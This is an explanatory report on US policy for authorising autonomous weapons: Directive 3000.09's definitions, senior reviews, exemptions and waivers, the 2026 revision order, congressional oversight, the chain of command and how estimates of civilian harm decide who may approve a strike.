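# Who authorises the use of autonomous weapons, and what they know about the risks

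## What an autonomous weapon is and which decisions need a person's approval

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. One example, the US Navy's Phalanx, is a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles and aircraft approaching a ship. It entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it, as the law professor Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The word "authorisation" covers approvals at several points: officials let a design go ahead, lawyers review it, a commander orders its use, and an operator switches it on.

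The definition follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which the department first issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same definition, as did the chair of the UN talks on autonomous weapons in a June 2026 draft. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls this the predominant view and says it is broad enough to include mundane equipment that armed forces have had for decades.

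On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 American policy on autonomous weapons, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. In late September, after the deadline, the news agency IANS reported in *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* that the new version had still not come out, so the 2023 text remained the published policy.

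### Who selects the target

The department classifies weapons by what the operator does, and the machine's sophistication hardly matters, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If the weapon selects the target, it is autonomous. The department calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. If an operator selects the target, the weapon is semi-autonomous, however much it does afterwards.

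A semi-autonomous weapon may find possible targets, identify and track them, rank them, time the shot and steer itself to impact, but an operator must select the target. The Department of Defense accepts the selection of an individual target or a "specific target group", meaning a discrete set such as a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft. A general class of target, such as a model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who picks out six tanks on a ridge road has therefore selected a target, but a weapon sent after any T-72 in the valley is autonomous because the operator has not selected which tank to attack.

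A "fire and forget" homing missile steers itself after launch, and some models switch on their seeker, the sensor that finds the target, only when they are well on their way. Nobody checks what the seeker then picks up. The department still counts such a missile as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator chose. The classification therefore depends partly on a probability and on how people use the missile. The same missile would fit the definition poorly if it were fired at long range down a crowded strait.

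Phalanx, a ship's close-in gun, is easier to classify. It searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed the target, and Sari notes that it needs no operator input during that cycle. The crew decides only what kind of object the gun may fire at, and where and when it is on, so no sailor chooses the particular missile. Phalanx is therefore autonomous, and it is operator-supervised as long as the crew can stop it. It has probably caused little alarm because its targets are military by nature and few civilians are present where navies use it.

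The clearest case is the Harpy, a loitering munition (a drone that carries a warhead and destroys itself in the attack) made by Israel Aerospace Industries. In autonomous mode it circles a region for up to nine hours until it detects emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radars, then homes in on the source. Gregory Allen notes in a 2022 CSIS commentary, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, that the company openly acknowledges the Harpy is an autonomous weapon. The HARM missile also attacks air-defence sites, but Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre to distinguish the two. A person directs a homing missile, which then has only a short flight to find its target. A Harpy crew need not know that there is a radar in the area.

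A delay between selecting a target and attacking it can make a weapon autonomous. Noah Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, imagines a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular tank formation, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Tan thinks that letting the drones search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the search stays inside the original area, and he wants the Pentagon to clarify the definition. That seems right, because the operator selected a specific group of tanks at launch, but once they have scattered the drones are in practice looking for a type of tank in an area. The Pentagon sets no limit on how old a selection may be.

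The directive's exclusions include mines, cyber weapons and systems that are not weapons. Sari classes software that recommends targets to a human headquarters as a decision aid rather than an autonomous weapon, because it applies no force. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues instead that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

### In, on and out of the loop

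Public debate mostly uses different terms. Popular Science's *Think Tank Publishes Report On Tanks That Think* summarises the standard definitions, given by Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon identifies a target but needs the human's approval before firing. A human is "on the loop" if the weapon fires without approval but the human can stop it from firing again. A human is "out of the loop" if the weapon picks targets and attacks on its own.

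The Congressional Research Service matches these phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. The match is loose because fire-and-forget missiles count as semi-autonomous, and therefore as having a human in the loop, even though they need no further human approval after launch.

The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in either the 2012 or the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, but senior officers have believed that policy requires one. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that policy required a human within the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, said a similar rule for lethal attacks on people was "well within our current policies". Allen, writing for CSIS, says that no such requirement exists. The confusion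 is odd because Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, also helped to define the phrase, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023) in *NOTEWORTHY*.

The department requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service reads this as human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, which is much broader than manual control. In a 2018 paper, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term, with no fixed level for every case. A commander can therefore satisfy the policy before launch and have no part in what the weapon does afterwards.

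A person in the loop may also contribute very little to the decision. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional commission in September 2026 that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that in many situations the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the machine's recommendation (Defense News, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

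### Seven decisions that "authorisation" can mean

Suppose a US military service wants a new munition like the Harpy, which searches for air-defence radars and attacks them. People face seven decisions between the first design and the explosion.

1. Whether to develop it. The head of the service submits the proposal, and three top defence officials must approve it before formal development begins (the senior review). Defensive guns like Phalanx can skip this step. A munition that goes out to attack radars cannot.
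2. Whether it passes the legal review. Lawyers examine whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. The service head must see that the review takes place, and the department's General Counsel coordinates. The officials in the senior review need a preliminary version before development and a completed one before fielding.
3. Whether to field it, which means making it available for operations as distinct from tests and exercises. Three top officials decide again, this time with trial results to look at.
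4. What the rules of engagement allow. Senior political and military leaders settle when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. They might permit the munition only after hostilities have begun, or forbid it within some distance of a city. In the United States the Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders may tighten them for an operation.
5. Whether to order a particular use. This falls to a commander who holds engagement authority, the power to order an attack. The order might cover two types of radar in one valley between midnight and six.
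6. Whether to activate it. A trained operator loads the radar library and the boundaries, checks the munition's status and launches it.
7. Whether to abort. If the munition has a working data link, the operator or the commander can call it off.

A person may be unable to call off an attack once an autonomous weapon is operating. Scharre, quoted by Brookings, describes a loitering munition as a weapon that works in such a way that no human can intervene. Its engineers and operators must therefore decide in advance when it will stop pursuing a target. The Department of Defense requires weapons to be designed to end an engagement, or get further input from an operator, if they cannot complete it within the time and area that their commander and operator intended.

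Approval at one of these points does not count as approval at the next, so a unit can own a lawful, tested weapon and still lack permission to fire it. For example, a memorandum on counter-drone weapons that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in September 2026 changed the legal and safety reviews but not the rules on operational use, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Under the memorandum, lawyers have ten days to finish a review once they have the information they need, and the services may not repeat one another's safety reviews. Buying or delivering a system also does not count as success until operators can use it lawfully and safely.

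The separation also means that the people involved know different things. The officials who approve fielding can study the test results, but they cannot know which valley the munition will search or what else will be transmitting there that night. The commander knows which valley it will search, but may not know how often the munition picks the wrong emitter. That depends on what the testers measured and how much of it reached the unit.

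### Approving a class, an area and a period

A commander who orders a missile strike on a radar that analysts have found approves an attack on that particular radar, whereas one who sends out a radar-seeking munition approves a description of the target, a boundary for the search and a length of time. Horowitz gives an example on land in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*: engineers train an algorithm on images of, say, Russian tanks and put it in a loitering munition, which flies to an area, turns on its seeker and looks for them. Nobody knows at launch which tank it will find. Sari concludes that people and machines share the selection of targets even in a truly autonomous weapon, because a person chooses the category and the system finds the specific target.

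The commander therefore accepts a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability. The munition may hit the radar the commander hoped it would. It may also find no target before its time runs out, hit a decoy, or hit a real enemy radar beside a clinic. It may home in on a transmitter that merely resembles one in its library of target signals.

In an invented example, each munition has a 70 per cent chance of striking an enemy radar, a 25 per cent chance of finding nothing and a 5 per cent chance of striking something the commander never meant to attack. A commander who approves twenty should expect one wrong strike on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. But they may well not be independent, because all twenty munitions carry the same target library. A flaw in it could cause no wrong strikes on one night and five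 on the next.

The uncertainty with a missile aimed at a known radar is mostly about where the warhead will land. The loitering munition adds uncertainty about what the target is and who is near it.

The Department of Defense defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. Its policy is to reduce the probability and consequences of such engagements "to acceptable levels", which it says does not mean the lowest possible risk, since a force could reach that by never firing. The department publishes no figure for what is acceptable. One of the under secretaries is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and the officials in the senior review must judge whether testing was adequate given the harm an unintended engagement could do.

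### The rules of war that every approval must meet

Three rules of the law of war apply to any attack, whatever the weapon. Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. The duty to verify is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. Sari considers it customary law too, which would bind states that never ratified the treaty, such as the United States.

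The duty to verify targets is hard to reconcile with approving a class of target. According to Sari, the ICRC holds that the operator must complete verification before launch. Sari replies that the operator cannot do this in full, because the duty applies to the actual person or object the weapon will strike, which nobody has identified at launch. Proportionality raises the same problem, since an attacker can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only after verifying the target. The commander using the radar-seeking munition can find out how many people live in the valley, but not how many will be standing next to the radar.

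## Who approves an autonomous weapon before it is fielded in the United States

Under the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023), three senior officials must all approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must all approve it again before it is fielded, meaning before a unit can use it in operations. Some classes of weapon are exempt. Both approvals require the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, a civilian who oversees strategy and relations with allies, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and maintenance, before fielding.

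### From proposal to fielding

A service that wants the radar-hunting munition can do a good deal of work before it needs any of these approvals, because formal development starts late. In the largest programmes it starts at Milestone B, when a weapon leaves the research stage and engineers begin designing it for production, and in others it starts after a preliminary design review. Fielding has a stricter definition, which covers prototypes if troops use them in operations, so even a munition that the service calls an experiment needs the second review before troops use it that way.

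Before the senior review, someone has to decide whether the weapon needs it. If they decide it does not, department rules must require the programme to document why, before formal development and again before fielding. The service can ask the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group for advice, but the published directive does not require it to do so, nor does it require the three senior officials to check an exemption.

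If the weapon needs the review, the head of the service sends a request to the Under Secretary for Policy, whose Emerging Capabilities Policy Office handles it. The working group then helps the senior officials consider the department's various interests. Its members, who must be government employees or serving military personnel, represent the three under secretaries, the General Counsel, the chief digital and AI officer, the director of operational testing and several parts of the Joint Staff. The group can warn a service about likely problems before the request goes in, but it cannot approve or refuse a weapon.

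The officials must verify different things at each review:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows commanders and operators appropriate judgment over the use of force | Equipment, training and procedures have demonstrably allowed it, in line with the law of war and rules of engagement |
| Time and area | The weapon will keep to the intended limits, or else stop or ask an operator | No separate check |
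| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, along with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic trials, including enemy action | Trials assess performance and reliability, and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
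| Operators | No separate check | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
| AI, if any | Plans exist to follow the department's AI ethics principles | Use will be consistent with those principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Only the first review has a separate check on the risk to non-targets. This is odd, because the first review mostly covers a design and a set of plans, while the second covers a weapon that exists. The officials who approve fielding will presumably learn about that risk from the trial results and the legal review, but they do not have to conclude separately that the finished munition is as safe for bystanders as its designers promised.

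Before a weapon is fielded, trials must assess its reliability under realistic conditions, as thoroughly as the potential harm from an unintended engagement warrants. But the directive sets no level of reliability that the weapon must reach, so a thorough report on an unreliable weapon could satisfy this requirement. An official who wanted to refuse the weapon would have to rely on the directive's more general requirements.

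Monitoring may be a weak point. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed ten officials who were building AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was tiny, some projects were at an early stage and not all of them were weapons, so the survey does not prove that an autonomous weapon has reached troops without monitoring, but it does suggest that officials should ask about monitoring.

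### When a changed weapon needs a new review

An approval covers a weapon for particular purposes and conditions. A modified version must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, target sets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the original approval no longer covers it. Adding another radar of a familiar type to the munition's library would probably not require new reviews. Retraining the munition to attack trucks probably would, and moving it from an empty desert to a port full of civilian ships with their own radars might.

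The department does not define "substantially", so how much a service can change without seeking another approval depends a lot on how broadly officials worded the first one. If they approved a munition for use against "air-defence radars", the service can change more than if they named two radar models and one region.

The Congressional Research Service notes that if machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again to confirm that it has kept its safety features. An older weapon that becomes autonomous through a modification counts as new, so a software update could make an ordinary missile subject to the senior review.

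### Weapons that skip the review

The department exempts four classes of weapon. It does not explain why in the directive, but most of the reasons are easy to guess.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the review because an operator selects their targets. The exemption doesn't cover weapons that also have an autonomous mode, such as a missile that can switch between the two. In its 2012 directive, the Department of Defense also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing their own targets if they lost communications. The department removed this rule from the 2023 version. The change may make little practical difference, because a drone built to choose targets when its link fails has an autonomous mode and so needs the review anyway.

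Defensive weapons like Phalanx are exempt if an operator supervises them and they fire at materiel (equipment). They must be protecting a crewed vehicle or vessel, or an installation with people in it, against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. The case for this exemption is strong because the attack leaves seconds to respond, people will die if the defence fails, and an operator can stop the gun. The limit to materiel does not fully rule out deaths, because a crewed aircraft is also equipment on an ordinary reading.

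Supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels were added to the list of exemptions in 2023. This exemption is harder to justify. The military has an interest in protecting uncrewed fleets, but that is a weaker reason for haste than protecting a crew. The wording also does not require the weapon to be responding to a fast or massed attack. Read literally, it would cover a drone boat's gun that selects and fires at approaching craft, as long as the boat is on operations, the gun is there to defend it and an operator can intervene.

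Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel are exempt even without a supervising operator. The 2012 directive gave some forms of electronic attack as an example. Jamming the wrong receiver usually does less harm than destroying it, and the jamming can be stopped.

An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and approval through the normal process for buying weapons. Commanders may not use it outside its exempt role without the senior officials' approval. Without that approval, a unit could not take a gun approved for defending a base to the front and set it to find and attack vehicles.

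### The waiver for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Breaking Defense, a trade publication, pointed out when the current directive was new that the waiver can cover either approval or both. The directive does not define urgent need, limit how long a waiver lasts or set conditions that the weapon must meet instead.

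There is a sensible case for a waiver. If an enemy began sinking ships with a new type of drone, and the Navy had a promising interceptor that did not fit any exemption, waiting for the full review could lead to more deaths than the interceptor's faults would. But testers would probably also have had the least time to find those faults in such an emergency.

The 2023 revision made a waiver easier to obtain. Under the 2012 text, the three approving officials could request one, and the wording suggests they would do so together. Now any one of the four officials who take part in the two reviews may request it. On paper, one under secretary and the Deputy Secretary could field a weapon over the objections of everyone else in the process.

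The older directive barred the Deputy Secretary from waiving the legal review, and the current one does not. The change is probably less alarming than it sounds, because service heads have a separate duty to ensure that lawyers review their weapons, and a waiver does not affect that duty. A waiver can remove the senior officials' duty to verify that the lawyers have finished.

### A standard without a number

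The department publishes no figure for "acceptable" risk and does not say how confident the officials must be. It wants testing, training and procedures to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. In 2012 it had written that these measures would "ensure" the weapon worked as expected. The newer phrase is more accurate, since no set of trials can guarantee what a weapon will do in a war.

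A numerical standard could require, for example, 95 per cent confidence that a munition attacks the wrong object in fewer than one engagement in a thousand. There are good reasons not to apply the same figure to every weapon, since an error rate that is tolerable for a gun shooting at missiles over the open sea could be too high for a munition circling a city. The department therefore ties the standard of testing to the possible harm, so that officials can demand better evidence where a mistake would be worse. Individual programmes may well have unpublished thresholds.

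Without the number, outsiders have nothing to compare a decision with, so they cannot tell whether the officials held two similar munitions to the same standard, or relaxed the standard because a war was going badly.

### What is known about the review's use

Little about the senior review is public. According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had needed the review in the roughly seven years since the department created it. The services may not have been trying to build anything that required it, or the exemptions and the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon may have covered nearly everything they wanted, since Phalanx and most homing missiles are exempt.

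Officials have revealed little since. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023), a defence technology news site, that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of March 2026, senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. The public therefore does not know whether the three officials have ever refused to approve one.

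Congress has tried to find out through three laws:

- Section 251 of the 2024 defence act obliges the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, with a description of the change and the reasons for it.
- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires a yearly report through 2029. It must list the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials approved under the directive and those that received a waiver, with dates in both cases, according to the text in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies. It must also list weapons still under review and weapons that did not win approval. The first report was due on 31 December 2025, as DefenseScoop (2024) reported.
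- Section 1061 of the 2026 act, the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, requires notice to Congress within 30 days of a waiver, including the weapon, the rationale and how long the waiver will last. It also adds information on legal reviews to the yearly report.

The yearly report could answer the question that the 2019 statement left open, at least for the committees that receive it. The Congressional Research Service described the requirement almost three months after the first deadline but gave no count of approvals, waivers or refusals. The four lists Congress asked for would also omit any weapon that a programme had classed as exempt from review, so the committees could receive a complete report without learning of those decisions.

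These laws let Congress learn about decisions but not block them, and they depend on the department's cooperation. War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, published in October 2026, describes an administration that has disputed Congress's authority to limit its power under the 2026 act, or has refused to follow Congress's directions. It argues that lawmakers would have to respond with budgets, oversight and even impeachment, because they cannot legally force a disobedient executive to comply.

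### Critics and defenders

Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy organisation that campaigns against autonomous weapons, accepted that the department was serious about having policies and processes, but called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the new version seemed designed to help bring such weapons into the arsenal. The text has loopholes that support these complaints. A programme can class its own weapon as exempt, "urgent military need" is undefined, and three officials can decide for themselves what risk is "acceptable".

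Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office led the 2023 rewrite of the directive, called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. He said the rewrite aimed to clarify the language, and that the directive sets requirements without prohibiting any particular weapon. Allen, writing for CSIS, had already pointed out that people mistake the policy for a stricter one. On this view, the lack of a ban is not a loophole, because the department never intended to impose a ban.

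The changes between the two versions partly support both sides. The 2023 text loosened the waiver and added the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. It also added the working group, the check on risk to non-targets, the limits on the area of an attack and the monitoring requirement. Klare's description leaves out these four additions, and Horowitz's understates the significance of the exemption and the looser waiver.

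But Horowitz's defence does not really answer Human Rights Watch, which also thought that the revision left the policy largely unchanged but objects that the policy was too weak to begin with. They disagree about whether a procedure can protect people if it allows officials, in principle, to approve any lawful weapon. It can if officials sometimes refuse, so a record of refusals would be important evidence, but neither side has one.

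### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, required an update to the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that to keep up with AI. According to CSIS, the directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle.

The order leaves the content of the revision fairly open. The president wants national security agencies to speed up their use of AI by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and complains that earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy". The same memorandum calls for reliable, controllable AI and rigorous testing. It also makes commanders and agency heads accountable for keeping AI use within the law on civil liberties. It contains no instruction to keep or abolish the senior review. An official could cite it to support either cutting the review to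 one signature or adding more tests.

A week later Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the department would prevent a hurried revision from causing harm. Gallego (2026) worried about friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also worried that an enemy might trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing an ally's civilians, hoping the ally would then close its bases or airspace to US forces. Hegseth's office had not replied when Gallego spoke to NOTUS the following week (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

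A defence official told NOTUS that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop". Senior officers made the same mistake in 2021, and it is worrying to hear it from a department that is about to rewrite the directive. Horowitz was calmer about the revision and told NOTUS that the military could be trusted to prioritise reliable weapons, but still thought Congress should put the human role in decisions about force into law.

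By 5 December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department had not published a revised directive, so nobody outside government can say what the revision will change. Section 251 gives the department 30 days to tell the defence committees about any change, so the committees might learn of a new version before the public does.

The revision may have to accommodate Autonomous Warfare Command, a new organisation the Pentagon is building to bring the services' separate drone efforts together. The Pentagon wants the command to reach its first operational stage by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities". At present the service secretaries, the head of Special Operations Command and the directors of defence agencies submit weapons for senior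 review. If the new command starts developing its own weapons, the department will need to decide whether its commander can submit them too.

The senior review is currently an internal policy, which the Pentagon can change or drop without asking Congress. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence act that would write the existing process into law, add testing criteria and set up a record of failures and near misses, as Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. The House passed its bill in July, but Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version the same month in protest at the war with Iran, and War on the Rocks found no progress by October.

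### Counting delay as a risk

Hegseth has changed the incentives for officials who approve counter-drone systems. In a memorandum of 28 September 2026, he told them to treat any delay in handling a request as an operational risk, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*. Many of these systems would not need the senior review anyway, because the exemption for local defence covers a weapon that selects drones attacking a base with people in it, if an operator can stop the weapon. The ordinary approvals are the main check on these exempt weapons.

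An official who refuses a request must now send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led group that coordinates defences against drones, ExecutiveGov reports. Every obstacle to approval must have a named owner, a deadline and a way to escalate the dispute. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's office. Officials must also use test results and approvals from other parts of the government. They must issue interim or conditional approvals where testing indicates "low or manageable" risk, a phrase that the memo's published summary does not quantify either.

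Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance on 5 November. Officials must record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force, according to Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The correction also rerouted completed legal reviews, which now reach the department's General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser.

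Counting delay as a risk is reasonable, because a base without a working defence is exposed for as long as the paperwork takes, and an official who considers only the dangers of the new weapon will refuse too often. But the published rules make refusing harder than approving. An official who refuses must write an explanation and send it to a task force whose job is to speed things up, and no matching duty for an official who approves appears in accounts of the memo. An official with real doubts about a weapon's test results may find it easier to approve it "conditionally" than to defend a refusal.

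The memo does not expand anyone's permission to fire, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

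## Who may order a particular use of an approved weapon

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does not specify the rank of the person who may order the use of an approved weapon. It names by office the three officials who approve a weapon for fielding, but they do not order its use. The directive requires people who "authorize the use of, direct the use of, or operate" autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to take appropriate care and obey the law of war, treaties, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. These duties are the same whatever the person's rank, and whether they authorise a month of attacks or launch one munition.

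The department asks more of combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region such as the Middle East or for a function such as special operations. They must use a weapon in a way that fits its design, testing, operator training and approval. If the department approved a missile only as semi-autonomous, a commander may not switch on an autonomous mode, even if a battle is going badly. These duties limit what a commander may order but do not determine which subordinates may order it.

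### From the president to the operator

By law, the American chain of command runs from the president to the Secretary of Defense and then to the combatant commander, unless the president directs otherwise. The under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs are not in it, so the officials who studied a weapon's test results do not command the people who use it. For each operation, the combatant commander usually appoints a joint force commander, who directs air, land and naval components. Ships, brigades and missile batteries come under these components.

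The joint force commander holds engagement authority and may delegate it to subordinates. The rules of engagement set its limits. Under the American standing rules, a commander may generally use any lawful weapon for a mission unless the rules restrict it or reserve it for higher approval. So if the rules for an operation do not mention autonomous weapons, whoever may order an ordinary missile strike can probably order the use of an autonomous weapon too.

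In an invented operation using the same radar-hunting munition, the president orders the campaign, and the Secretary approves rules that allow attacks on air-defence radars. The combatant commander keeps the authority to approve any attack within five kilometres of a city. The joint force commander delegates authority over other attacks to the head of the air component, who lets a battery commander launch munitions into one valley at night. An operator then loads the boundaries and fires. Each person can narrow what the next may do, but cannot delegate authority they do not have.

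Unit commanders, however, do not need permission to defend their units against an attack or a clear intention to attack. They have both a right and a duty to do so. A ship's captain can therefore switch on a defensive gun without first asking an admiral.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command could change who has the power to order attacks. It would be a combatant command under a Senate-confirmed four-star officer, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. In October 2026 it was still a concept, and the office preparing it dealt with strategy, money and acquisition. Some of the regional commanders' power to order attacks would move to the new commander if the command ran operations, but not if it only supplied them with weapons and trained crews.

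### Planned targets and urgent ones

American forces choose most targets through a procedure called joint targeting. The details below come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the latest public edition. The Pentagon has since revised it at least twice without publishing the revisions.

Deliberate targeting covers targets the force already knows about. Staff officers in the air, land and naval components nominate them, and analysts work out what each one does for the enemy and what damaging it would achieve. A coordination board, usually led by the deputy commander or another senior officer, reviews a prioritised list of targets. The joint force commander approves the list or delegates that approval. Planners then match weapons to targets and send orders to units. Some attacks have a fixed time, and others are carried out when called for.

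Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up too late for the list. It has six steps:

1. Find a possible target.
2. Fix it, which means confirming its identity and location.
3. Track it.
4. "Target" it, a confusing name for the step in which staff check the rules, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and get approval.
5. Engage it.
6. Assess the result.

The most urgent cases are time-sensitive targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* defines them as targets that need an immediate response because they are valuable and fleeting, or because they endanger friendly forces or soon will. A mobile missile launcher preparing to fire would be an example.

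For these targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend giving engagement authority to the command post that has the best information and a direct link to the crew. They also want commanders to make as many decisions as possible in advance. The joint force commander should explain how much risk is acceptable, so that when time is short a junior officer on the scene can apply that judgment without a long discussion. The acceptable risk depends on the war. For example, a commander might accept more danger to civilians to destroy a chemical weapon in a major campaign than to hit a lesser target in a limited operation.

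An aircraft with its own sensors and weapons can carry out nearly all six steps itself, with a much shorter approval process. An autonomous munition also changes the order of the steps. In the 2018 procedure, people identify and locate the target in step two, and an officer uses that information to approve the attack in step four. With the radar-hunting munition, the officer first approves a description of the target, and the munition then finds, fixes, tracks and engages a radar.

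Staff can check that the description is lawful and complies with the rules of engagement, but not that whatever the munition eventually hits will match it. Newer tactics may deal with this problem, but the services' shared manual, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution.

### How expected civilian harm decides who approves

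A commander who can order a strike on a radar in an empty desert may not be allowed to order the same strike beside a block of flats. The commander's authority depends on an estimate of collateral damage, meaning unintended harm to civilians and their property. The public version of the method is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015). Its successor is classified, according to the trade publication Defense Daily. A course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) shows that analysts still train on an instruction in the same series, so the basic approach is probably the same even if the numbers have changed.

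Analysts first ask whether someone has positively identified the target. They then ask whether civilians or protected objects are within range of the weapon's effects, and whether a different weapon or method would spare them. If neither would, they estimate how many civilians the attack would injure or kill. Finally, they ask whether that harm is excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher commander.

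The calculation has five levels, and analysts stop at the first one that gives a low estimate. At each level they draw a zone around the target, large enough to cover the weapon's dangerous effects and its likely error. The error has two parts: how far the weapon may land from its aim point, and how far the aim point may be from the true target. Analysts combine them as

total error = √(delivery error² + target location error²)

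where each of the two parts is the radius that should contain 90 per cent of cases. If the delivery error is 6 metres and the location error 8, the total is 10 metres.

At the first three levels, the estimate is low if an unprotected person outside the zone would have less than a 10 per cent chance of being seriously wounded. At the fourth level, planners must set the warhead to explode inside the target building or underground, and they accept less than 1 per cent structural damage to neighbouring buildings. If something that needs protection is still inside the zone, analysts move to the fifth level and estimate the number of casualties.

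They compare this number with the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a figure in the rules of engagement. If the estimate is above the cut-off, the target is classed as "CDE 5-High" and goes through a separate approval process for sensitive targets. The president or the Secretary of Defense decides who may approve what, and sets the cut-off. If neither gives guidance, combatant commanders may set their own thresholds.

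Suppose, using invented figures, that a brigade commander may approve strikes with no expected civilian casualties, a joint force commander may approve up to five, and anything higher goes to the Secretary. A strike with three expected civilian casualties would go to the joint force commander. These limits determine who approves a strike, but not whether it is lawful. Killing two civilians to destroy one truck could be within the joint force commander's limit and still be disproportionate.

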